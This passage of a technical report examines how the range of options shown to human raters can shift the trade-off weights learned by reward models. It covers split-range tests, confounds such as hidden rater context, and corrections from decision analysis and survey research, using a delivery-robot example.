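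False alarms become more likely if the company tests many attributes. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The company should therefore decide in advance which attribute matters most, or use a stricter significance level.

#### Repeated judgments by the same rater

These sample sizes assume that each rater judges one target pair. Ten judgments from one person provide less information than single judgments from ten people, because someone who hates hard braking will tend to choose the smoother trip every time. Each rater's answers form a cluster, and *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that extra measurements add nothing if everything within a cluster is identical.

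To account for this, researchers multiply the number of judgments by the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of judgments per rater, and ρ measures how similar one rater's judgments are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). Suppose each rater judges ten target pairs and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is then 2.8, so the company needs 1,078 judgments per group instead of 385, which takes 108 raters per group.

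If each rater's judgments are more alike, having raters judge several pairs reduces the number of raters needed by less. *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development* used the same method for repeated measurements of children, with a ρ of 0.57. At that value, the company would need about 236 raters per group if each judged ten pairs, and about 220 even if each judged hundreds.

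Treating every judgment as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow, so the company could mistake the influence of a few unusual raters for a range effect.

### What else could change the weights?

Fitted weights can differ between two query sets even when the range has no effect on raters. The table shows how a range effect and four other causes would appear in a split-range test.

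| Cause | Choices on the target pairs | Exchange rate from the target pairs | Exchange rate from all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range effect | Change | Changes | Changes |
| Curved values | Same | Same | Can change |
| Mixed raters | Same | Same | Can change |
| Less consistent raters in one group | Move towards 50% | Same | Same |
| Rescaled attributes | Same | Same in original units | Same in original units |

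#### Curved values

Suppose the burden of a delay grows with its square root, so the first 10 minutes bother someone as much as the next 30. If delays are evenly spread from 0 to L minutes, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.8/√L. The slope is 0.253 per minute for delays of 0 to 10 minutes and 0.126 for delays of 0 to 40 minutes.

The weight on each minute has halved, and the exchange rate has doubled, although the person has not changed. A relative thinker with g = 0.5 would produce the same result. The weight in a Bradley–Terry fit might not fall by exactly half, but it would fall for the same reason.

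Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that this problem is general. When the true relationship is curved, the slope of the best straight line depends on where the data lie. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) notes that the slope does not depend on where the data lie if the relationship is straight.

Comparing the two groups' choices on the target pairs rules out this explanation. Someone with fixed square-root values would see the same two delays in either group, so they would have no reason to answer differently.

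#### Mixed raters

Companies usually combine the choices of many people, who may disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity.

A Bradley–Terry fit with hidden context provably ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each option any score.

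Under this rule, adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose trip A is fast but has several hard brakings, while trip B is slower and smoother. Sixty percent of raters prefer A, so the reward model scores A higher. The company then adds trip C, which is as smooth as B but much slower. Everyone prefers B to C, but the 40% who dislike hard braking still prefer C to A.

| Trip | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
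|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model now scores B above A. Adding C widened the range of delays. Delay seems to matter less as a result, as relative thinking predicts, but no rater changed their mind.

Adding near-copies of existing options can cause a similar problem. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that this can substantially change the learned reward when raters disagree. They propose giving less weight to options that closely resemble others.

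Random inconsistency alone does not cause these reversals if it affects all options equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, in that case, the reward model ranks options by their average value to raters.

The target pairs also rule out this explanation if the company assigns raters at random. Both groups then have roughly the same mix of people, so about 60% of each should choose A over B whether or not C is in the set.

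Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a way to detect hidden context without a new experiment. Their models estimate a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, and r² measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses themselves. In one version, r² was 0.89 for data about helpfulness and 0.77 for data about harmlessness, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A low r² suggests that something is missing, but developers can't tell from it whether that is the rater, the instructions or the range. If all the data came from one range, a range effect might not lower r².

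Companies should record who made each judgment, because they may not be able to work it out later. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying the mixture of preferences in a group of raters requires rankings of at least three responses, so choices between two are not enough.

#### Less consistent raters

As in choice surveys, when people choose less consistently, all their weights get smaller but the exchange rates between them stay the same. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a broader model, with the amount of randomness fixed at 1. Because that amount is fixed, fitting the model to more erratic raters produces smaller weights. Developers can rule out this explanation for a change in weights by comparing exchange rates instead of separate weights.

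The target pairs can also help distinguish a range effect from added randomness if raters favor the option with less delay in some pairs and the other option in others. Doubling the randomness would move a 60% share for the option with less delay to 55%, and a 40% share to 45%. A range effect that made delay matter less would lower both shares. However, the exchange rate can also change if tired raters stop paying attention to one attribute, so the two groups should have sessions of the same length and difficulty.

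#### Rescaled attributes

Analysts often rescale attributes before fitting a model. If they divide each delay by the range of delays, the weight on delay behaves like a normalised weight and should grow as the range widens.

Rescaling can even make a range effect appear to go in the opposite direction. Suppose each minute of delay has a weight of 0.2 with the narrow range and 0.1 with the wide one. If the rescaled weights are 2 and 4, delay seems to matter twice as much with the wide range, even though each minute matters half as much.

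Analysts can exclude this explanation by converting the weights back to the original units before comparing them. In the peatland survey, Glenk and colleagues divided prices by 100 before the analysis and reversed the scaling when they calculated willingness to pay. A neural network has no single weight to convert, but analysts can give both groups' reward models the same trips and find how many minutes a trip must save to make up for one more hard braking.

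### Cheaper checks

#### Matched pairs in existing data

If a company already has comparisons from two query sets with different ranges, it can look for pairs that appear in both, or that closely match on every attribute it can measure, and check whether raters chose differently. This resembles the split-range test but lacks random assignment, so the two sets may also differ in their raters, dates or instructions. Any of these differences could cause a false alarm or hide a real effect. Close matches may also be rare, especially among chatbot responses.

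If the pairs appeared in random order, some raters will by chance have seen a long delay early in the session and others will not. The company could also compare how these two groups judged the next few pairs. The groups would soon have seen similar ranges, however, so this check could miss an effect that takes time to develop.

The company can still test for curved values with only one query set. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) suggests giving some parts of the data more weight, refitting the model and checking whether the coefficient changes. For example, the company could fit the model once with short delays weighted more heavily and once with long delays weighted more heavily. If each minute matters more in the first fit, a straight line is probably the wrong shape. *maars* (2021) describes software that does this reweighting for ordinary linear regression.

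The weight may also vary by chance, so the company needs a significance test. Even a perfectly stable weight would not rule out a range effect, because if all the raters saw delays of 0 to 40 minutes, the range may have affected every part of the data equally.

#### AI judges

Running the split-range test on AI judges costs much less than hiring hundreds of people. Procaccia and colleagues did something similar with responses to a single prompt. They used language models to label two datasets, one of which contained extra near-copies of responses. The near-copies changed the standard reward model much more than they changed the weighted version the researchers proposed.

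If the judge sees each pair in a separate conversation, it has no information about the range. The company has to include the surrounding pairs in the prompt, or have the judge work through them in one conversation. It should also show each target pair in both orders, because many judges favour the option in a particular position.

AI judges often give the same answer every time, so one close comparison may not reveal a change in the exchange rate. The company can instead ask the judge to choose between a slower trip and a faster one with two more hard brakings, varying the time saved from 3 to 15 minutes in one-minute steps. It can then find where the judge switches to the faster trip. If that point moves from about 6 minutes to about 12, the exchange rate has doubled.

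A thousand runs of one judge all come from the same model, so they aren't equivalent to answers from a thousand people. *JudgeProfile* found that judges weight attributes differently, so a company that uses several judges should test each of them. Tests on judges also can't show how human raters would respond. Even a judge trained partly on people's choices may react differently to a list of examples in its prompt than a person does to an hour of comparisons.

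#### The highest price shown

Glenk, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2024) propose a check that needs no new data in *Enhancing the face validity of choice experiments*. Researchers calculate the average willingness to pay for the best possible combination of attributes, then compare it with a limit, usually the highest price in the survey minus the lowest price above zero. If the top price in a survey about chicken breast is $10 a pound but the results imply that people would pay $30 on average, something has probably gone wrong.

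Estimates exceeded the limit in 65% of the 304 samples that Glenk and colleagues examined, and in half of those cases they were more than twice the limit. The check cannot distinguish between the possible causes, which include a top price that was too low, respondents who ignored the price, and respondents who agreed to pay because it seemed responsible.

A robotics company could measure the trade-off in minutes of delay. Suppose trips have between 0 and 5 hard brakings. With the narrow range and a rate of 3 minutes per hard braking, avoiding all five is worth 15 minutes, which is over the 10-minute limit. With the wide range and a rate of 6, it is worth 30 minutes, which is under the 40-minute limit.

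The check would therefore flag the result from the narrow range and pass the one from the wide range, even though the wide range had doubled the exchange rate. If the rate had stayed at 3, avoiding all five hard brakings would have been worth 15 minutes in both cases, and the check would still have flagged the narrow-range result and passed the wide-range one.

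## Do decision analysts' corrections work for AI training?

If a split-range test shows that raters' exchange rates depend on the range, the developer still needs a reward to train on. Decision analysts have faced this problem for decades and usually respond by changing the question. Survey researchers instead add warnings and reminders, and machine learning offers other options. But analysts developed their methods for a few people with time to think about one decision, while an AI developer may need thousands of quick judgments.

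### Swing weighting

Suppose delivery trips have delays of 0 to 40 minutes and up to five hard brakings. To find a rater's swing weights, an analyst would ask them to imagine the worst trip, which is 40 minutes late with five hard brakings, and say which problem they would fix first. Someone who accepts at most 3 minutes of delay to avoid one hard braking would fix the delay, because five hard brakings are as bad to them as 15 minutes of delay.

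Fixing the delay gets 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points fixing the hard brakings should get, and the consistent answer is 37.5. Each minute is then worth 2.5 points (100/40) and each hard braking 7.5 points (37.5/5), so the exchange rate is 3 minutes per hard braking. If delays ranged only from 0 to 10 minutes, the same person would fix the hard brakings first, giving them 100 points and the delay about 67, which implies the same exchange rate.

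Real answers usually change less than this. Suppose a rater gives the right weights for the narrow range, then adjusts them for the wide one with an RSI of 0.62, Fischer's figure for swing weights. Their exchange rate would rise from 3 to 4.2. If relative thinking were as strong as Somerville found, ordinary comparisons would give a rate of 4.8, so swing questions might only replace one range effect with a slightly smaller one.

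Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, suggests that people adjust too little because they seem to choose numbers mainly to show the order of the attributes. If the least important attribute starts at 10 points, someone might rate four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70. If the most important one starts at 100, the same person might rate them 70, 80, 90 and 100. The top attribute gets seven times the weight of the bottom one in the first case, but only 1.4 times in the second. Someone who uses numbers this way will change their weights only when a new range changes the order.

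Asking for answers in words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. In one of Pöyhönen's experiments, "strongly more important" stood for a ratio of 5 on one scale and 2.33 on another, but people used it about equally often (22% and 18% of the time). Developers who ask whether a response is "slightly" or "much" better should therefore be careful about turning those words into numbers.

### Trade-off questions

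In a trade-off question, the rater adjusts one option until it is as good as another. For example, one trip might be 40 minutes late with no hard brakings, and the other might have five hard brakings and an adjustable delay. Someone with an exchange rate of 3 minutes per hard braking would set that delay to 25 minutes. The 15-minute difference offsets the five hard brakings, so the analyst can calculate the rate without using the range, provided that every minute matters equally.

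The weights can still depend on which attribute people adjust. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei had 336 people weight an apartment's rent, commute and distance to shops. When people adjusted their most important attribute to match the others, their second most important attribute got an average weight of 0.27. When they adjusted the other attributes to match a swing in the least important one, that average was 0.33.

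Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei attribute this to people starting from the worst level and adjusting too little. In the delivery example, a rater might lower the delay from 40 minutes to 28 instead of 25, which would imply a rate of 2.4. Combining both kinds of question gave the middle attribute a weight of about 0.30, and the researchers recommend this approach because the two errors should partly cancel. That is plausible, but the experiment could not show that the combined answer was more accurate because nobody knew the participants' true weights.

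Trade-off questions are also hard to answer consistently. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 people weight attributes of nuclear waste sites with four methods. Answers were the least internally consistent with the trade-off method. Pricing out, in which people put a monetary value on each improvement, produced the weights closest to those of managers at the US Department of Energy, although the managers could have been wrong too. Borcherding and colleagues recommend using the trade-off method and pricing out together, with an analyst helping people to correct inconsistent answers.

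Baron describes a version that gives no range for either attribute. Baron and Greene (1996) asked people to name a tax amount and a percentage cut in land purchases for national parks that would be equally bad, and this made answers more sensitive to quantity. A robotics company could similarly ask raters for a number of minutes of delay and a number of hard brakings that are equally bad. The question would not suggest a range, though a rater who had just seen many 40-minute delays might still have them in mind.

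### Could raters answer these questions?

Raters could probably answer swing and trade-off questions about attributes they can count, such as minutes of delay. A simulator can also change a trip's delay without changing anything else.

These methods are harder to use on text because accuracy and tone have no natural units, and "from the worst accuracy to the best" means little without examples. A company could show people two versions of a medical answer, one with the wrong dose and one with the right dose, and ask whether correcting the dose matters more than cutting 200 words. That makes the swing specific, but people's judgments may not apply to other errors or topics. Trade-off questions are even harder because making a response longer usually also changes its detail and clarity.

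The number of questions is another obstacle. Finding trade-off weights for n attributes takes at least n − 1 questions, so the 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile* would need at least 86. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei's questionnaire took nearly 17 minutes on average, although it covered only two small problems, one with two attributes and one with three. They discarded 68 of the 404 completed questionnaires because the answers were out of range or identical where they should have differed.

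A more realistic use is to ask a small panel a few trade-off questions and compare their answers with the reward model's trade-off rates. If the panel's rate is 3 minutes per hard braking and the model's is 6, the company has a discrepancy to explain. In robotics, it could put the panel's rate directly into a linear reward. A neural network has no single weight that sets this rate, so the company would have to change the training data or add a penalty for departing from the panel's rate.

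### Fixed endpoints

Monat thinks analysts should use global scales instead of asking people to adjust their weights. If the buyer choosing among the three cars with nearly identical prices gives $12,000 a 10 and $20,000 a 0, the cars score between 4.875 and 5.125 on price, and the buyer can keep a weight of 0.7 on price.

With endpoints of 12 and 35 miles per gallon for fuel economy, the most expensive car scores 5.52 overall, and the others score 4.98 and 4.92. (Monat's published totals are different because they use new weights and leave two attributes on their old scales, but the same car wins.)

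Monat tested this method on 42 students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, using the same cars at prices from $22,900 to $23,100. Participants chose their own endpoints and said how important each attribute was. They also gave swing weights based on the actual differences between the cars.

The best-equipped car came first for everyone with fixed endpoints and for 41 people with swing weights. The methods differed more on the other two cars, one of which cost $100 more but had slightly better fuel economy and style. The more expensive car ranked higher for everyone with fixed endpoints, but the cheaper one ranked higher for six people with swing weights. In a similar experiment with televisions, 100% of people ranked the second and third models as Monat expected with fixed endpoints, compared with 77% with swing weights. With electric guitars, the methods did about equally well.

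Monat counts a preference for the cheaper car as an error, but a buyer could reasonably prefer to keep the $100. The test also favoured fixed endpoints, because prices were always nearly equal and a method that ignored price would have scored perfectly. A fairer test would include some products whose prices differ enough to matter.

The weights are better evidence that some people did not adjust enough. Among people for whom the two methods disagreed about the cars, the median swing weight on price was 0.33. At that weight, all the other differences between the worst and best levels, including three points out of ten for performance, would together be worth only about $400. Among the rest, the median was 0.11, which would make those differences worth about $1,600.

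Monat gives three reasons why swing weighting might fail. The comparisons may be too difficult, people may think their values should not change with the options, and they may dislike giving a low weight to something vital. For example, if every design for a bridge is very safe, the swing weight on safety should be small, but an engineer may not want to give it a small weight. Two-thirds of the participants in the car experiment preferred to state importance rather than give swing weights.

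But a weight still has to match its endpoints. Participants' worst prices ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. Suppose a buyer named $18,000 as the best price and $30,000 as the worst. If they had named $60,000 as the worst price and kept the same weight, each dollar would have counted for less than a third as much. Monat suggests that people unconsciously think of suitable endpoints when they call something important, but acknowledges that nobody has confirmed this. In the experiment, participants were told to disregard the cars' data when they stated importance, and nothing ensured that they thought of the endpoints they had just named.

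Monat also worries that combining fixed endpoints with swing weights would correct for the range twice. That would not happen if the swings ran between the fixed endpoints. The weight would then measure how much the full $8,000 difference between $12,000 and $20,000 matters, and the score would measure how much of that $8,000 each car saves.

The main advantage of fixed endpoints for AI training is that they stay the same when the query set changes. A company could define a delay of 0 minutes as a 10 and a delay of 60 minutes as a 0 for every rater, and define the ends of an accuracy scale with example responses. This would suit a company that scores each attribute separately. Raters who only pick the better of two responses never use the scale, so the endpoints could affect them only through instructions or practice examples. In the study by Zawadzki and colleagues, showing people every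 price in advance made no significant difference.

Raters should not have to invent the endpoints for unfamiliar attributes. In Monat's television and guitar experiments, people who knew little about the product mostly imagined the endpoints, while those who knew it well mostly drew on experience. Endpoints can also become outdated. Monat mentions a colleague who in 1973 considered 15 cents an excellent price for a gallon of gasoline and 40 cents a terrible one. By 2009, the colleague's endpoints were $1.25 and $4. Raters' ideas of an excellent chatbot answer may change even faster.

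### Consistency checks

An analyst can let contradictions occur, then point them out and ask the person to resolve them. Baron tested this in two experiments about health.

The 63 people in Experiment 3 judged side effects of cancer treatment, such as nausea and fatigue, making three related judgments at a time. For example, someone might say that a 50% chance of nausea is half as bad as certain nausea, and that nausea is 60% as bad as nausea with fatigue. A 50% chance of nausea should then be 30% as bad as nausea with fatigue. If the person said 36%, buttons appeared for raising either of the first two numbers or lowering the third. People could choose which numbers to change, but could not continue until all three were consistent.

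Halving the chance or duration of a side effect should have halved its badness. The ratio averaged 0.526 before the corrections and 0.505 afterwards, and the latter was not significantly different from 0.5. The buttons alone could have caused some of this change, because they more often called for a correction in that direction. But people made larger changes when a correction made them more sensitive to quantity than when it made them less sensitive, which suggests that they were not just clicking until the program let them continue. The original error was small, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work on a rate that had doubled.

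In Experiment 4, 58 people compared health conditions such as blindness in one eye and total blindness. They first made each judgment on a separate screen, then saw related judgments three at a time. On half of these later screens, the program also suggested consistent numbers, which people could ignore. The table shows how far the comparison between the mildest and most severe conditions exceeded the value implied by the other two comparisons. The figures are converted from Baron's average logarithms.

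| Method | Separate screens | Together, no suggestions | Together, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 91% | 29% | 12% |
| Direct judgment | 78% | 20% | 10% |

Most of the improvement came when people saw the three judgments together, before any suggestions. They were also answering for the second time, so practice may have helped. Experiment 4 measured only consistency, not sensitivity to quantity, and people can become consistent by changing a good answer to match a bad one.

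#### Why one-click comparisons are not enough

For a consistency check, the analyst has to know which answers came from the same person, show that person the conflict, and let them decide what to change. Baron notes that this is difficult with ratings of whole options, because the person would have to reconsider a great many answers at once.

Comparisons have the same problem. Suppose a rater accepts three hard brakings to save 15 minutes but refuses one to save 6 minutes. The first choice implies that avoiding a hard braking is worth at most 5 minutes, and the second implies that it is worth at least 6. A company could show the rater both choices and ask about them, but many such conflicts will be random, like some of the inconsistent answers in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies.

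A range effect may not cause any conflict in a rater's answers. A rater who sees only delays of 0 to 40 minutes can use a rate of 6 minutes per hard braking throughout and never contradict themselves. To reveal the effect, the company would have to show the same rater both ranges, estimate a rate for each, and then ask, for example, "You accepted 3 minutes per hard braking in the first set and 6 in the second. Which is closer to what you think?"

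This could take few questions if the company chose them well. Suppose the smallest time saving for which a rater would accept one extra hard braking is between 1 and 16 minutes. Four questions would locate it to within a minute if the rater were perfectly consistent. Real raters would need more questions, and the first range they saw might still affect their answers in the second.

A chatbot could run these dialogues cheaply, but raters might agree with whatever it proposed, much as people usually accepted the choices Wu had swapped. A company could test for this by randomising which rate the chatbot mentions first and checking whether that changes raters' final answers.

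Pöyhönen also recommends interactive weighting, and reports that learning about the method reduced weighting biases in a small experiment, though Pöyhönen calls this result very preliminary. Training raters to recognise range effects would be easier than interviewing each of them, but there is much less evidence that it would work.

### Scripts and reminders

Survey researchers have tried a simpler remedy. A "cheap talk" script warns people that respondents often overstate what they would pay. *Augmenting short cheap talk scripts with a repeated opt-out reminder*, by Ladenburg and Olsen, describes a reminder that appears before each choice and tells people to choose neither programme if both are too expensive.

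Researchers developed these tools to make hypothetical answers more realistic, but they may also reduce the effect of the prices shown. *Mitigating Cost-Vector Effects in Stated Choice Experiments* (Börger, Glenk and colleagues, 2025) tested a script and a reminder together in a German survey about marine management. The range and size of the prices had a considerable effect on willingness to pay, which was substantially smaller when people received the script and reminder. This is the most direct evidence that changing the instructions can reduce such an effect in choices, although the study cannot separate the effect of the script from that of the reminder.

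AI developers would have to reword the warning about overspending, because raters do not pay for the trips they judge. A reminder could instead say that a minute of delay is just as bad for the customer whatever other trips appear in the session. Such instructions don't always work, as Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt found when they told students to consider the range.

Most AI comparisons also lack an opt-out. A company could add a fixed alternative to every pair, such as cancelling the delivery or giving a standard response. That would give raters the same reference point in every query set, but it would change the task from choosing the better option to deciding whether either is good enough.

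Reminders probably need to be repeated. *Out Sight, Out of the Constrained Mind* reports that a script in a survey about offshore wind farms had a detectable effect only in the first three of six choices. If the effect fades that quickly, one reminder at the start of a session with hundreds of comparisons will do little.

### Asking about features separately

Some machine learning researchers ask people about individual features (their term for attributes) as well as overall preferences. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which of two mushrooms was better overall and which had the better colour, shape, smell and so on. In another version, people also described which features mattered to their choice. The program treated the other features as irrelevant and created extra training examples by swapping them between the two mushrooms.

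With this extra information, the reward models needed fewer comparisons to become accurate. In a study of 36 people, those who answered only the extra feature questions found the task harder and took longer than those who made ordinary comparisons, but those who also gave descriptions did not. Participants were applying scoring rules that Peng and colleagues had given them, so the study did not test how people make their own trade-offs.

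Feature questions avoid range effects mainly because they collect so little information. A 5-minute delay is better than a 10-minute delay whatever range of delays people are shown, but this doesn't show how many minutes of delay one hard braking is worth. That rate still has to come from overall comparisons.

Raters' descriptions of what mattered could even introduce a new range effect. If two trips have delays of 5 and 6 minutes but very different numbers of hard brakings, the rater may mention only the hard brakings because the delays are nearly the same. A program trained to treat delay as never mattering would then ignore a 40-minute delay. Peng and colleagues use a more cautious rule that swaps only the values in the pair, so only the difference between 5 and 6 minutes would be treated as irrelevant to this choice.

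Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, ask people about individual features to learn how the situation changes a feature's importance. For example, a robot's distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot but not when it is cold. People compare two situations and say in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as keeping its distance from the stove. The program uses these answers to learn a "calibrated" version of the feature, then learns the trade-offs between calibrated features from overall comparisons.

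In simulations, this method needed about a tenth as many overall comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, not counting the feature questions. In a 12-person study, participants thought the calibrated features matched their preferences better than the original ones. Their ratings improved with more training questions but levelled off between 50 and 100 per feature.

This does not correct a range effect, because "context" here means the scene around the robot, such as the stove's temperature, not the other options a rater has seen. But it could help when equal steps matter by different amounts. A company that first learns that the step from 0 to 10 minutes of delay matters more than the step from 30 to 40 need not fit a straight line to both. The curve it learns would still depend on how the program turns choices into distances between levels.

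Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' program also rescales each calibrated feature using the lowest and highest values that feature produced during training. The weights therefore behave like normalised weights, so a developer should fix those endpoints in advance or convert the weights back to the original units.

### Matching the ranges expected in use

A company could also collect comparisons over the range of delays it expects once the robot is in service. If most deliveries will be 0 to 15 minutes late, raters would compare delays in that range. The learned rate would then match how people judge those delays, and a straight line fitted to curved values would be most accurate for the delays the robot will usually have.

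This does not remove the range effect, and the rate may still differ from the one raters would endorse after reflection. The company also has to predict the range, which training may change. If the robot becomes more punctual, the company can mix some older trips into later rounds to keep the range of delays constant.

Narrow ranges also provide no evidence about rare but serious outcomes, such as an hour-long delay, and they make the weights less precise. If delays vary only a quarter as much, the company may need up to about 16 times as many comparisons to estimate the weight on each minute equally well, because precision depends on the square of the differences in delay.

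### Putting the range into the model

The company could also let the range affect raters and account for its effect when fitting the reward. It could give each minute the weight b_D × (R/R₀)^−g from the delivery robot example, where R is the range the rater saw and R₀ is a reference range, and estimate g, the strength of the range effect, along with the other weights.

Comparisons from a single range cannot separate b_D from the strength of relative thinking. If everyone sees delays of 0 to 40 minutes, the data determine only the combined weight on each minute, so a large b_D with strong relative thinking fits exactly as well as a small b_D with none. A split-range test can separate the two because it varies the range. If the fitted rates are 3 minutes per hard braking for delays of 0 to 10 minutes and 6 for delays of 0 to 40, then quadrupling the range doubled the rate, so g is 0.5.

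The company now knows how the rate changes with the range, but not which rate is right. Each row of this table fits the same data equally well:

| Range assumed to give the true weight | Minutes per hard braking |
|---|---|
| 0–5 minutes | 2.1 |
| 0–10 minutes | 3.0 |
| 0–20 minutes | 4.2 |
| 0–40 minutes | 6.0 |

Choosing a row requires an assumption from outside the comparisons. The company could use the range it expects in service, the delays people know from ordinary life, or the rate that raters endorse in a consistency check. Somerville was able to estimate relative thinking in shoppers because the shoppers had separately stated how much each product was worth to them. A panel's answers to trade-off questions could provide similar information, although the range might have affected those answers too.

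The formula's power curve is also an assumption. Two ranges are enough to estimate g, but testing the curve would take at least three. If the range of hard brakings changes too, the company needs to vary the two ranges separately. It also has to decide whether R is the range in the whole query set, the session so far or the current pair.

Errors grow when the company uses the formula outside the ranges it tested. Suppose the rate for delays of 0 to 40 minutes could be anywhere from 4.5 to 8. Then g could be between about 0.29 and 0.71, and the predicted rate for delays of 0 to 80 minutes could be anywhere from 5.5 to 13. Estimates for ranges between the tested ones would be much safer.

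Relative thinkers and focusers could also cancel each other out in the average g. Estimating a separate g for each rater would solve this, but each rater would have to see several ranges and make many comparisons. With a neural network, a developer could supply the range as an extra input and hold it at one value when scoring new outputs. The developer wouldn't need to choose a formula, but would still have to choose that value.

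The table shows which parts of each correction AI developers could use.

| Correction | Usable as it is | Usable with changes | Not usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | For a few measured attributes | With example responses to mark the ends of each range | For dozens of qualities of text |
| Trade-off questions | For robot behaviour in a simulator | With a small panel, to check a fitted rate | Where changing one quality changes others |
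| Fixed endpoints | For scoring measured attributes | With shared examples, and weights that refer to them | With importance weights unrelated to the endpoints |
| Consistency checks | For interviews with a small panel | With each rater's choices summarised as one rate per range | With anonymous one-click comparisons |
| Scripts and reminders | None of the existing wording | With new wording, repeated during the session | As a single warning about overspending |
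| Separate feature questions | To learn which levels are better | To learn curved values, with fixed units | To learn exchange rates on their own |
| Pairs from the expected range | When the range is known and stable | With older outputs mixed into later rounds | For rare outcomes outside the range |
| Range in the model | None without data from several ranges | With a split-range test and an assumed reference range | To find the true rate from comparisons alone |
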